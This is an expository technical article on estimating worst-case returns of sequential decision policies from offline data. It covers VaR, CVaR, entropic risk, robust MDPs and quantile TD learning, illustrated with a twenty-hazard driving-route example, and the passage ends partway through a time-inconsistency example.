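# Estimating the worst-case outcomes of sequential decisions from fixed data

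## Decisions judged from records alone

Estimating the worst-case outcomes of sequential decisions from fixed data is a problem in statistics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting over many steps. An analyst has a decision rule that has not yet been used, such as a treatment plan or the control software of a vehicle, and records of how earlier decisions turned out. The analyst cannot run further trials, but wants to know how badly things could go when the rule makes many decisions in a row and each one changes the situation for the next.

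### States, actions and returns

At each step of a hospital patient's care, a doctor reads the patient's vital signs and picks a treatment. The patient's condition then changes, partly because of the treatment and partly by chance. The state is the patient's condition at that step, the action is the treatment, and the reward is a number that scores the step, such as a large negative number for a death. For a robot, the state might be its sensor readings and the action a motor command. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A trajectory is one complete run, with its states, actions and rewards in order, and the horizon, $H$, is the number of decisions in it.

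The standard mathematical model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six items: the set of states, the set of actions, the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, the probabilities $d_0$ of the possible starting states, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. This assumption fits real patients poorly, because symptoms and test results only partly reveal the underlying condition, and Levine and colleagues suggest a partially observed version of the model for medicine. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that counting the whole history as part of the state always restores the Markov property. But hardly any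 two patients then share a state, which leaves very few records for each one.

With these items in place, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ is a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The $\pi$ factors come from the policy, and all the others come from the environment. Swapping one policy for another therefore changes only the $\pi$ factors, and many methods for judging a policy from old records use this fact.

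The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, discounted where $\gamma$ is below 1, and higher is better:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1}.$$

When the number of steps is known in advance, $\gamma$ can be set to 1. Otherwise, Murphy interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the process ends at the next step, so the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. The choice of $\gamma$ matters a good deal for worst cases. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a disaster sixty steps away keeps less than 5% of its weight, so an analyst can unintentionally leave it almost entirely out of the estimate.

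Because chance affects every step, the same policy can give a different return each time it is run from the same starting state. Reinforcement learning usually tries to maximise the mean return. A worst-case estimate describes the low end of the distribution of returns. Analysts summarise this low end with measures such as value at risk (a low quantile of the return) and conditional value at risk (the mean return over the worst fraction of outcomes).

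### Why some policies need judging offline

Running a policy many times is the obvious way to learn how it performs, but it can be dangerous or expensive. Levine and colleagues write that in medicine it is hard to ask clinicians to use even a fully trained policy on a patient, and out of the question to ask them to use a partly trained one. Testing a dialogue system is expensive because every trial needs live people. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) adds that a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while an algorithm converges, and that a vehicle controller has to work from the outset. The problem is greater for worst-case outcomes, because observing a one-in-a-thousand disaster takes about a thousand trials on average and means causing the disaster.

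In the offline setting, the analyst has a fixed dataset and cannot add to it. The behaviour policy is the decision rule that produced the records. It need not be a single written rule, and the analyst may not know it; in hospital data, it is how a few hundred doctors made their decisions. The target policy is the rule under examination. Off-policy evaluation uses data from the behaviour policy to estimate how well the target policy would perform. The older term "batch reinforcement learning" means much the same as "offline reinforcement learning", but Levine and colleagues avoid it because "batch" has other uses in machine learning.

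Off-policy evaluation estimates what would have happened under a different policy, and it depends on conditions that the records alone cannot guarantee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists two that matter especially here. Positivity requires that the behaviour policy had some chance of taking every action the target policy would take. If no doctor in the records ever gave the high dose, any figure for its effect comes from the analyst's assumptions. Sequential exchangeability requires that the recorded history account for whatever influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If doctors gave a strong drug to patients who looked worse in ways that nobody wrote down, the drug will appear deadlier than it is. Where both conditions hold, an analyst can, for example, give each recorded trajectory an importance weight, which is how many times more likely the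 trajectory is under the target policy than under the behaviour policy.

The form of the records also matters. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes datasets of whole trajectories from datasets of isolated steps, each sampled independently, and reviews a result showing that the difference can decide whether learning is feasible. In that result, the model class can represent the value of every policy, and the data include everything any policy might reach. Even so, no algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for every problem from a reasonable number of isolated steps, while whole trajectories make it possible. Hospital histories and vehicle logs record whole trajectories.

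Long horizons add another difficulty, because a policy that acts a little differently from the recorded behaviour soon reaches states that the records barely contain. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result about copying an expert. A learner studies recorded states, each labelled with the right action, and ends up with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on similar states. The best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over a run of $H$ decisions grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one early mistake can carry the learner into unfamiliar states, where that error rate no longer applies. If the learner may instead collect new states by acting, and receive the right labels for them, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$. With 100 decisions and an error rate of 1%, ignoring a constant, the first upper bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, and the second is one mistake in the whole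 run.

### Evaluating a policy and choosing one

Evaluation starts with a fixed policy. Choosing a policy means searching many candidates for the one with the best estimate, which an analyst cannot do soundly without being able to estimate the value of a single fixed policy. When data support is poor, meaning the records contain few of the states and actions that matter, Steier advises analysts to settle for an interval estimate of a policy's value and delay deployment until they have more data.

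The two tasks also go wrong in different ways. Every estimate has some error, and the policy with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value was overestimated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) measured how large it can get. They built an artificial version of the problem of placing refugees in cities where they are likely to find work, in which no placement rule could beat random assignment. They then followed a common method. They fitted a predictive model to past placements, used it to choose a rule, and used predictions again to evaluate that rule. The method reported employment gains of around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%.

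Bastani and colleagues show that choosing a policy with one half of the data and judging it with the other is not enough when the evaluation still relies on a predictive model, because models fitted to the two halves can share the same systematic errors. Of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions that they found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 used such models to evaluate their policies. The published refugee gains could still be real, and one of the teams involved has since established gains without a predictive model, but the original method would have produced estimates that large either way. Bastani and colleagues studied average outcomes, but the same mechanism applies to worst cases. An analyst who picks the policy with the mildest estimated worst case will tend to pick one whose disasters happen to be missing from the records.

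### Chance and lack of knowledge

All of these estimates involve two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance and remains until the coin lands, however much data one collects. More data would reduce the uncertainty about the word, which a dictionary could settle. This kind is called epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge.

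A policy can look dangerous because the analyst knows little about it or because its outcomes depend on chance. The distinction may not matter to someone who must act immediately, since even odds are the same whatever their source. It matters when that person can wait, refuse or gather more data. More records may show that a poorly understood policy is safe, but they can only measure the danger from chance more exactly, so someone still has to change the policy or accept that risk.

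The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that what counts as irreducible depends on what the data describe. A crash that seems random in a log of speeds, for example, may become predictable in a log that also includes road temperatures. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that researchers have used each term for several different mathematical quantities and that two concepts are not enough. They also make a point that matters for worst-case estimates: a model trained on finite data can only estimate how much of the uncertainty is due to chance, and that estimate can be badly wrong. The distinction is still useful as long as people don't treat the model's estimate as the true value.

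In a sequential problem, lack of knowledge means that the records fit more than one environment. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe many possible Markov decision processes that agree on the observed data and differ beyond it. Some methods gather these into a set of plausible models and look for the worst one. Ni and colleagues treat the case where the environment changes after the recording separately, since an analyst could then know the old environment perfectly and still be wrong about the new one.

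### A route with twenty hazardous places

In a small example, a vehicle drives a route with 20 hazardous places and has a 1% chance of crashing at each one, independent of the others. A crash ends the trip. The return is 20 for a completed trip and −100 for a trip with a crash, with no discounting. As a Markov decision process, the state is the next place on the route (or "crashed", or "arrived"), the only action is to drive on, and the whole reward comes at the end. To begin with, the target policy drives exactly as the recorded drivers did, so the records are direct evidence of its returns.

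The vehicle completes the trip only if it gets past all 20 places, which has probability $0.99^{20} = 0.818$. The true chance of a crash per trip is therefore

$$1 - 0.99^{20} = 18.2\%,$$

and the mean return is about −1.9.

The analyst does not know that the chance of a crash at each place is 1%, and has only five recorded trips, none with a crash and each with a return of 20. On this road, five trips in a row go well with probability $0.818^5$, or 37%. A much safer road, with a crash chance of 0.1% at each place and 2% per trip, would produce the same record 90% of the time. A more dangerous road, with a crash chance of 3% at each place and 46% per trip, would still produce it about 5% of the time. The outcome of the next trip would be a matter of chance even if the analyst knew which of these roads the vehicle was on, and five trips are too few to tell.

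Here too, choosing among several options makes the estimate less reliable. Suppose the analyst has records of five trips on each of ten such routes, all equally dangerous, and recommends one with no recorded crashes. At least one of the ten will have no recorded crashes 99% of the time, so the analyst will nearly always be able to recommend a route that looks safe but has the same 18.2% chance of a crash as the rest.

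The example contains all three difficulties of worst-case estimation. First, risk accumulates, so a 1% chance of a crash at each place becomes an 18.2% chance over the trip. Second, conditions can change after the data are recorded. If winter doubles the risk at each place to 2%, the chance of a crash per trip rises to 33%, but the records of five summer trips don't show this. Third, data are scarce where they matter, since the analyst needs to know about crashes and has none on record.

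## What "worst case" can mean

At least seven different quantities are called the "worst case", so two estimates for the same policy can disagree simply because they measure different things. Suppose an analyst knew that the vehicle on the route has exactly a 1% chance of crashing at each place. There would still be several correct answers to "how badly could a trip go?": the lowest possible return is −100, the mean is −1.9, and the mean over the worst quarter of trips is −67.4. An analyst who has only a record of five trips without a crash needs yet other figures, because the crash chance itself is uncertain.

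Definitions of "worst case" differ mostly in two choices. The first is how far into the tail of outcomes to look to account for chance, from the average over all trips to the single worst trip. The second is how many models of the environment to guard against when the true one is unknown, from a single model assumed to be true to every model consistent with the records.

### How far into the tail to look

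If we take a single model as true, the most extreme definition of "worst case" is the lowest possible return, which mathematicians call the essential infimum. This is the largest number that the return has zero probability of falling below. For the route, it is −100.

Value at risk (VaR) is less extreme. At level $\alpha$ it is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return $G$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \min\{z : P(G \le z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

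On the route, a return of −100 has probability 18.2%. That is more than 10%, so VaR at 10% is −100. It is less than 25%, so VaR at 25% is 20, the return of a trip without a crash. Here $\alpha$ is the size of the tail. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) instead uses costs and gives the level as one minus the size of the tail, so its 95% corresponds to 5% here.

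VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If a crash cost a million instead of 100, VaR at 25% would still be 20. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two robot controllers, each with three possible costs that have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The costs are 1, 2 and 3 for the safe controller, and 1, 1.99 and ten billion for the dangerous one. At a tail of 30%, VaR is 2 for the safe controller and 1.99 for the dangerous one, so an analyst who goes by VaR picks the dangerous one. VaR works better when the only question is whether a single bad event, such as a collision, happens. Requiring VaR to stay above a threshold is then the same as capping the probability of that event.

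Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, takes the size of the losses into account. It is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, or equivalently the average of VaR over all levels up to $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\,du.$$

The worst quarter of trips on the route consists of all the crashes, which make up 18.2% of trips, and enough completed trips (6.8%) to fill the quarter:

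$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{25\%}(G) = \frac{0.182\times(-100) + 0.068\times 20}{0.25} = -67.4.$$

If a crash cost a million, this figure would fall to about −728,000.

Taking the mean of all returns at or below VaR works as a shortcut for CVaR only when no single return has a sizeable probability. On the route, the shortcut gives −100 at a level of 18% but −1.9, the overall mean, at 25%, because VaR at 25% is 20 and every trip has a return of 20 or less. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that the definition above avoids such jumps, because it counts just enough of the borderline outcomes to fill the tail. They also prove that the average of the worst $\alpha n$ returns in a sample of $n$ converges to CVaR as the sample grows. With 1,000 recorded trips under the target policy, an analyst can therefore estimate CVaR at 25% by averaging the worst 250.

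A formula from the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev gives CVaR without finding the quantile first:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_z \left\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(z-G)^+\big] \right\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The number $z$ is a trial cutoff, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it, scaled up by $1/\alpha$. For the route at 25%, a cutoff of 0 gives −72.8, and a cutoff of 20 gives $20 - 4\times 0.182\times 120 = -67.4$, which is the maximum. The best cutoff is also the VaR, so one search finds both. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extend the approach to distributions with jumps, which arise whenever a model consists of scenarios or a finite sample, and point out that linear programming can then handle large problems.

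The entropic risk measure does not cut off a tail at all. It uses every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more weight:

$$\rho_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\big[e^{-\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta > 0.$$

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives the risk measure's two limits: the mean as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the lowest possible return as $\beta$ grows without bound. On the route, its value is −15.2 for $\beta = 0.01$ and −83.0 for $\beta = 0.1$. CVaR covers the same range, from the mean at $\alpha = 1$ to the minimum as $\alpha$ approaches zero, but its parameter is easier to interpret, because a safety board would understand "the worst quarter of trips" but not "$\beta = 0.01$".

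A large $\beta$ can also require far more data. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies the nested version, which applies the measure again at every step. It proves that the number of records needed to find a near-optimal policy can grow exponentially with $\beta$ times the effective horizon. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the lower bound on that number by about 200.

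### How many models to guard against

All the route figures so far use the true crash chance of 1%. An analyst who has seen only five clean trips doesn't know that number, but can compute a lower confidence bound on the mean return. A 95% bound comes from a method that gives a value at or below the true mean for at least 95% of the datasets that might have arisen. If the crash chance per trip were above 45.1%, five clean trips would occur less than 5% of the time, so 45.1% is the upper bound on the crash chance. If the analyst also knows that the return from a crash is never below −100, the lower bound on the mean return is $20 - 120\times 0.451 = -34.1$.

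This bound describes the average trip, even though it looks cautious. With 10,000 recorded trips, of which 18.2% ended in a crash, the bound would rise to about −2.6, close to the true mean. CVaR at 25% would stay at −67.4, because more records don't change the risk of a crash.

The mean return under the worst plausible model is a related quantity. The analyst writes down a set $\mathcal{U}$ of plausible models and takes the lowest mean return that any of them gives:

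$$\min_{M\in\,\mathcal{U}} E_M[G].$$

These problems are called robust Markov decision processes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) relates them to a two-player game in which an opponent picks the environment. If the set contains every road with a crash chance of up to 3% at each place, the worst is the 3% road, with a mean of −34.7. This is close to the confidence bound because a 3% road is about the most dangerous one consistent with five crash-free trips at the 95% level. But the set need not come from data. An analyst who expects winter to double the danger can include a 2% road, with a mean of −19.9, and it will stay in the set however many summer trips are recorded. The percentile criterion is a milder version that ignores the worst small fraction of models.

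A lower prediction bound concerns the return of the next trip. If the analyst knew the model, the VaR at 10%, which is −100, would be a 90% bound. Without the model, the analyst can use the lowest recorded return, 20. If the next trip arises in the same way as the five recorded ones, it is no more likely than any of them to be the worst of the six, so its return falls below all five at most one time in six. Bounds made this way therefore have a coverage of at least 83%, meaning that they hold at least that often. Conformal prediction builds on the same argument.

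The same five trips thus give a lower bound of 20 for the next return and −34.1 for the mean. These figures are compatible because a bound that may fail one time in six may barely reflect an 18.2% chance of a crash. The argument from ranks needs 19 recorded trips to reach 95%.

| Quantity | Outcomes it describes | Models it guards against | Value on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible return | The single worst | One | −100 |
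| VaR | One quantile | One | −100 at 10%, 20 at 25% |
| CVaR | Average of the worst fraction | One | −67.4 at 25% |
| Entropic risk | All, with bad ones weighted up | One | −15.2 for β = 0.01 |
| Lower confidence bound on the mean | Average of all | Those the records leave open | −34.1 at 95%, from five clean trips |
| Mean under the worst plausible model | Average of all | Every model in a chosen set | −34.7 for up to 3% per place |
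| Lower prediction bound | The next one | Any, if the next trip resembles the recorded ones | 20 at 83%, from five clean trips |

An analyst can also combine risk aversion with uncertainty about the model, as *RASR* (2022) does. For example, CVaR at 25% under the worst road in the set is −100, since 46% of trips on the 3% road end in a crash.

### CVaR as a worst-case mean

The two axes meet in a second formula for CVaR, its dual form:

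$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\xi}\left\{ E[\xi G] \;:\; 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\; E[\xi] = 1 \right\}.$$

Here $\xi$ is a density that reweights the outcomes. It can make any outcome up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it is under the model, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. The worst case is the reweighting with the lowest mean. At $\alpha = 25\%$, this reweighting multiplies the probability of a crash by four, from 18.2% to 72.8%. The mean return is then $0.728\times(-100) + 0.272\times 20 = -67.4$, the same as the average over the worst quarter of outcomes.

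Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extend this to sequences. Their opponent changes the transition probabilities at each step, subject to a budget. Along any trajectory, the product of the factors by which it multiplies the probabilities may not exceed $1/\alpha$. They prove that CVaR equals the worst mean cost under such changes. On the route at 25%, the opponent sets the crash chance at 4% at the first place, rising to about 11% at the last. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, later refuted the 2015 paper's separate claim that its algorithm finds the policy with the best CVaR, but this does not affect the equivalence for a fixed policy.

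Chow and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker who optimises CVaR also gains robustness to errors in the model. This is true for errors within the budget, but the budget is set by $\alpha$, which reflects an attitude to risk rather than how much the analyst knows. The set of reweightings is therefore the same size after five trips as after a million. The reweightings also need not match any environment the analyst finds plausible. For example, they can make the chance of a crash rise steadily along a uniform road.

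Reweighting also cannot add an outcome that has zero probability in the model. Suppose the analyst sets the model's crash probability to the crash rate in the five clean trips, which is zero. Multiplying it by four, or by any other factor, leaves it at zero, so CVaR is 20 at every level. A set of plausible models that includes the 3% road gives −34.7 from the same records. CVaR protects against outcomes that are rare in the model, but it can miss outcomes that are absent from the model because the data were scarce.

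The entropic measure also has a dual form, which *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) uses to connect risk aversion with robust control. In this form, the opponent may choose any reweighting but incurs a penalty that grows with its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For $\beta = 0.01$, the opponent raises the crash chance on the route to 42.5%, which gives a mean of −31.0. Adding the penalty of 15.8 brings the total back to −15.2.

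### The coherence axioms

With so many measures available, mathematicians have asked which properties any sensible one should have. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four for finance and called measures that satisfy them coherent. For a measure $\rho$ of returns, where higher is better, they are:

- Monotonicity: if $G \le G'$ in every circumstance, then $\rho(G) \le \rho(G')$.
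- Translation invariance: $\rho(G + c) = \rho(G) + c$ for any fixed amount $c$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda G) = \lambda\,\rho(G)$ for any $\lambda \ge 0$.
- Subadditivity, in its form for returns: $\rho(G + G') \ge \rho(G) + \rho(G')$.

Majumdar and Pavone explain the axioms by imagining an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the risk. Under monotonicity, if one robot never costs more than another in any weather, it must not need a larger deposit. The common practice of adding the variance to the mean cost violates this axiom. In their example, a controller with equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 scores 3.75, and one with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 scores 3.44. The second never does better and sometimes does worse, yet it gets the lower, and therefore better, score because its costs vary less.

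Translation invariance means that a certain extra cost of 5 adds exactly 5 to the deposit. Positive homogeneity means that switching from euros to cents changes the figure only by the factor of 100. The entropic measure lacks this second property. If every return on the route doubled, to 40 and −200, the measure at $\beta = 0.01$ would go from −15.2 to −63.9, which is more than four times as far below zero. An analyst who uses it therefore has to choose $\beta$ with the units in mind. Some researchers think positive homogeneity is too strict. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives the financial reason that a very large holding can be harder to sell when buyers are scarce, so its risk may grow faster than its size. Convex risk measures, a wider class that includes the entropic measure, drop positive homogeneity and require only that the risk of a mix of two positions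 is no greater than the same mix of their separate risks.

Subadditivity means that two ventures together are at most as risky as the sum of the two apart. VaR violates it, as two vehicles on separate copies of the route show. Each has a VaR of 20 at 25%, which adds up to 40. But the chance that at least one of them crashes is 33%, so the VaR of their combined return is −80. An authority that used VaR to approve vehicles one at a time would see no danger in any of them and could still end up with a fleet that fails the same test. CVaR is subadditive. For the pair it is −95.9, while the two separate figures add up to −134.8. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

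How much this objection matters depends on whether there are separate costs to add. Majumdar and Pavone recommend subadditivity for robots in general, but they grant that its meaning is unclear when the parts of a cost cannot occur separately, as with a humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target. For a single vehicle's return, the more serious fault is that VaR ignores the size of a loss.

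The axioms also leave open how cautious to be, since the mean, the minimum and CVaR at every level all satisfy them. Under mild conditions, though, every coherent measure equals the worst mean over some set of probability distributions. The dual form of CVaR is one case of this theorem. Measuring risk coherently is therefore the same calculation as guarding against a set of models, and the two differ in where the set comes from.

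### Aiming for the lowest possible return

The minimum is the most literal reading of "worst case", but finite data alone cannot give a lower bound on it. For any set of records and any proposed bound, there could be an environment identical to the recorded one except for a one-in-a-million chance per trip of a disaster below that bound. A thousand recorded trips would miss the disaster 99.9% of the time, so an analyst could not rely on them to tell the two environments apart. Any bound therefore requires an assumption, such as a limit on how negative a reward can be. In the route example, the analyst knows the figure of −100 from how the rewards were set up, not from five trips without a crash.

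The difficulty grows gradually as the tail shrinks. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) estimates the whole distribution of returns from recorded trajectories and then computes risk measures from it. If the estimated probability of falling below any given return is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and returns span a range $D$, then CVaR is off by at most $D\varepsilon/\alpha$. The range on the route is 120. With an error of one percentage point, CVaR at 25% is accurate to within 4.8, but at 1% the possible error is 120, the entire range, so the bound guarantees nothing at 1% or below.

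The minimum also ignores probability. It is −100 both for a road with a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash and for a road where every trip ends in one, so it cannot rank them. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash would not drive at all.

There is still a good case for using the minimum where any catastrophe is unacceptable. Averaging lets gains offset disasters. If a completed trip were worth 1,000 instead of 20, the mean return on the route would rise to about 800 and CVaR at 25% to about 199, although crashes would be just as frequent and the minimum would still be −100. Someone who thinks no number of fast deliveries makes up for a death will see this as a reason to distrust the averages.

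The minimum also requires no probability estimates, only knowledge of which events are possible. An engineer who knows the strongest gust a drone can meet, and how far that gust can push it, may be able to prove that the drone never touches a wall. Majumdar and Pavone accept worst-case assessment for such low-level control tasks, including following a planned path. No driving policy would pass a worst-case test on an open road, so people who find crashes unacceptable have to settle for a cap on the probability of a crash. If the cap is one crash in 100,000 trips, a record of 5,000 trips without a crash is far too short to confirm that a policy meets it.

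## How chance builds up over a sequence of decisions

An analyst who knows the environment exactly still has to work out how chance at each step adds up over a trajectory. On the route this takes one line of arithmetic because a trip can end in only two ways, but most problems have many possible returns. The answer also depends on whether the analyst measures risk once, on the total return, or at every step.

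### The distribution of returns, one step at a time

The mean return obeys a recursion called the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the mean of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The whole distribution of returns obeys a similar one. If $G(s)$ is the random return from state $s$ onwards, $R$ the next reward and $S'$ the next state, then

$$G(s) \overset{d}{=} R + \gamma\,G(S'),$$

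where the sign $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Researchers call this the distributional Bellman equation. For a fixed policy and a fixed number of steps, an analyst can start at the end and work backwards.

On the route with $k$ places still ahead, the vehicle crashes at the next place with probability 0.01 and otherwise has $k-1$ places ahead. The chance $c_k$ of a crash somewhere in the last $k$ places is therefore

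$$c_k = 0.01 + 0.99\,c_{k-1}, \qquad c_0 = 0.$$

This gives 1% with one place left, 1.99% with two, 2.97% with three and 18.2% at the start. VaR, CVaR and the other measures based on a single model assumed to be true can all be calculated from this final distribution.

The exact calculation soon becomes too large. If each of twenty steps may or may not bring a loss, and the losses differ in size, the return could take $2^{20}$ values, or about a million. Algorithms therefore store a summary of the distribution. For each state, quantile temporal-difference learning stores $m$ estimates of the return's quantiles, at the levels $\tau_i = (2i-1)/2m$. With $m = 10$, the levels are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%.

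"Temporal-difference" means that the algorithm corrects its estimates for one state using its estimates for the next, without waiting for the trajectory to end. Suppose it observes a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$. It adds $r$ to each of the $m$ discounted estimates for $s'$, which gives $m$ plausible returns from $s$. It then adjusts each estimate $\theta_i(s)$:

$$\theta_i(s) \leftarrow \theta_i(s) + \eta\,\big(\tau_i - \text{share of the } m \text{ returns below } \theta_i(s)\big),$$

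where $\eta$ is a small step size. The 5% estimate rises by $0.05\eta$ if none of the returns lies below it, and falls by $0.95\eta$ if they all do. It settles where 5% of them lie below it on average.

Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) proved in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that these estimates converge. For the exact recursion, they measure the distance between two return distributions as the largest gap between their quantiles at any level, so the extreme tails count as much as the middle. Each application of the recursion multiplies this distance by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 applications reduce a starting error to 1% of its size. The proof needs only rewards with a finite mean, because the update depends on whether a return lies below the estimate and not on how far below. A return that is a million below the estimate moves it by the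 same amount as one that is 100 below.

The estimates converge to the answer the recursion gives when it keeps only $m$ quantiles at each state, and that answer can be far from the true distribution. The lowest estimate, at level $1/(2m)$, represents the whole lowest $1/m$ of outcomes, so the method gives no detail about smaller tails. Over a sequence of decisions, it can miss much larger tails too. On the route with $m = 10$, a crash at the last place has probability 1%, which is below the lowest level of 5%, so all ten estimates there are 20. At the place before, the chance of an immediate crash is again 1%, and the estimates stored for the last place include no crash risk to add to it. The same thing happens at all twenty places, so all ten estimates at the start of the route are 20, as if no trip ever crashed, although the true quantiles at 5% and 15% are both −100.

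Any number of quantiles below 50 gives the same result on this route. With 100 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.5%, so the method detects the danger at each place and estimates a crash chance of 20%, close to the true 18.2%. An analyst therefore has to choose $m$ according to the danger at a single step, which can be much smaller than the danger over the trajectory. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) proves that the error in the mean return calculated from these quantiles vanishes as $m$ grows. But the error bound contains an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, because errors accumulate each time one state's estimate relies on the next state's. The error may also shrink more slowly when the rewards have heavier tails.

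### Measuring risk once or at every step

Static CVaR is the measure from the previous section, applied once to the total return. Nested CVaR, also called iterated, recursive or dynamic CVaR, replaces the mean in the Bellman equation with CVaR:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(S')\big).$$

At each step, the analyst takes the worst fraction $\alpha$ of possible next states, and values those states in the same way.

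On the route at 25%, nested CVaR multiplies the chance of a crash at each place by four, to 4%. The vehicle then gets through all twenty places with probability $0.96^{20} = 0.442$, and the nested figure is

$$0.558\times(-100) + 0.442\times 20 = -47.0.$$

Static CVaR is considerably worse, at −67.4. It multiplies the probability of every trip that ends in a crash by four. Nested CVaR multiplies the probability by four only for a crash at the first place. The vehicle must survive nineteen places before it can crash at the twentieth, and nested CVaR makes each survival less likely, so it multiplies the probability of that trip by only 2.2.

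The order reverses when losses are small and spread over many steps. Suppose each of twenty steps independently loses 1 with probability 25%. The worst quarter of outcomes at each step consists entirely of losses, so nested CVaR at 25% gives a total loss of 20. The mean loss is 5, and static CVaR, which averages over the worst quarter of trajectories, gives a loss of 7.5. The probability of losing 20 is $0.25^{20}$, or about one in a trillion.

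So neither measure always bounds the other. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) describes nested CVaR as more cautious because it keeps a policy away from catastrophic states at every point, while static CVaR may accept them if the total return is good enough. That description fits the example of the twenty small losses, but not the route example, where a single rare event decides the outcome and nested CVaR is less cautious.

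A nested level of 25% also doesn't correspond to a fixed share of outcomes. The nested figure of −47.0 on the route equals the mean over the worst 33% of trips, whereas the nested loss of 20 corresponds to the worst trillionth of trajectories. The result depends on how finely the analyst divides time. Treating the route as two stretches of ten places lowers nested CVaR from −47.0 to −54.2, and treating it as a single stretch gives the static value of −67.4. Grouping the twenty possible losses into ten pairs reduces the nested loss from 20 to 12.5. Anyone who reports a nested figure therefore needs to state the length of a step as well as the level.

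Nested CVaR is easier to understand as protection against errors in the model. Deng and colleagues show that its recursion is the same as that of a robust Markov decision process in which an opponent, choosing afresh at every step, may make any next state up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely. If the danger at each place were really four times the recorded one, the mean return would be −47.0.

Some measures, such as the mean and the lowest possible return, give the same answer in their static and nested versions. The entropic measure does too when there is no discounting, because the logarithm taken at one step cancels the exponential taken at the step before it. With a discount factor below 1, they no longer cancel, and the two versions differ.

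### Plans that change along the way

Static CVaR is time-inconsistent, which means a plan that is best at the start can stop being best partway through, even when judged by CVaR at the same level and nothing unexpected has happened.

A small decision problem from Hau and colleagues illustrates this. The decision-maker starts in one of two situations, chosen at random with equal probability. In the first, they choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that yields 100 with probability 60% and −50 with probability 40%. In the second, they receive 10 and have nothing to decide.

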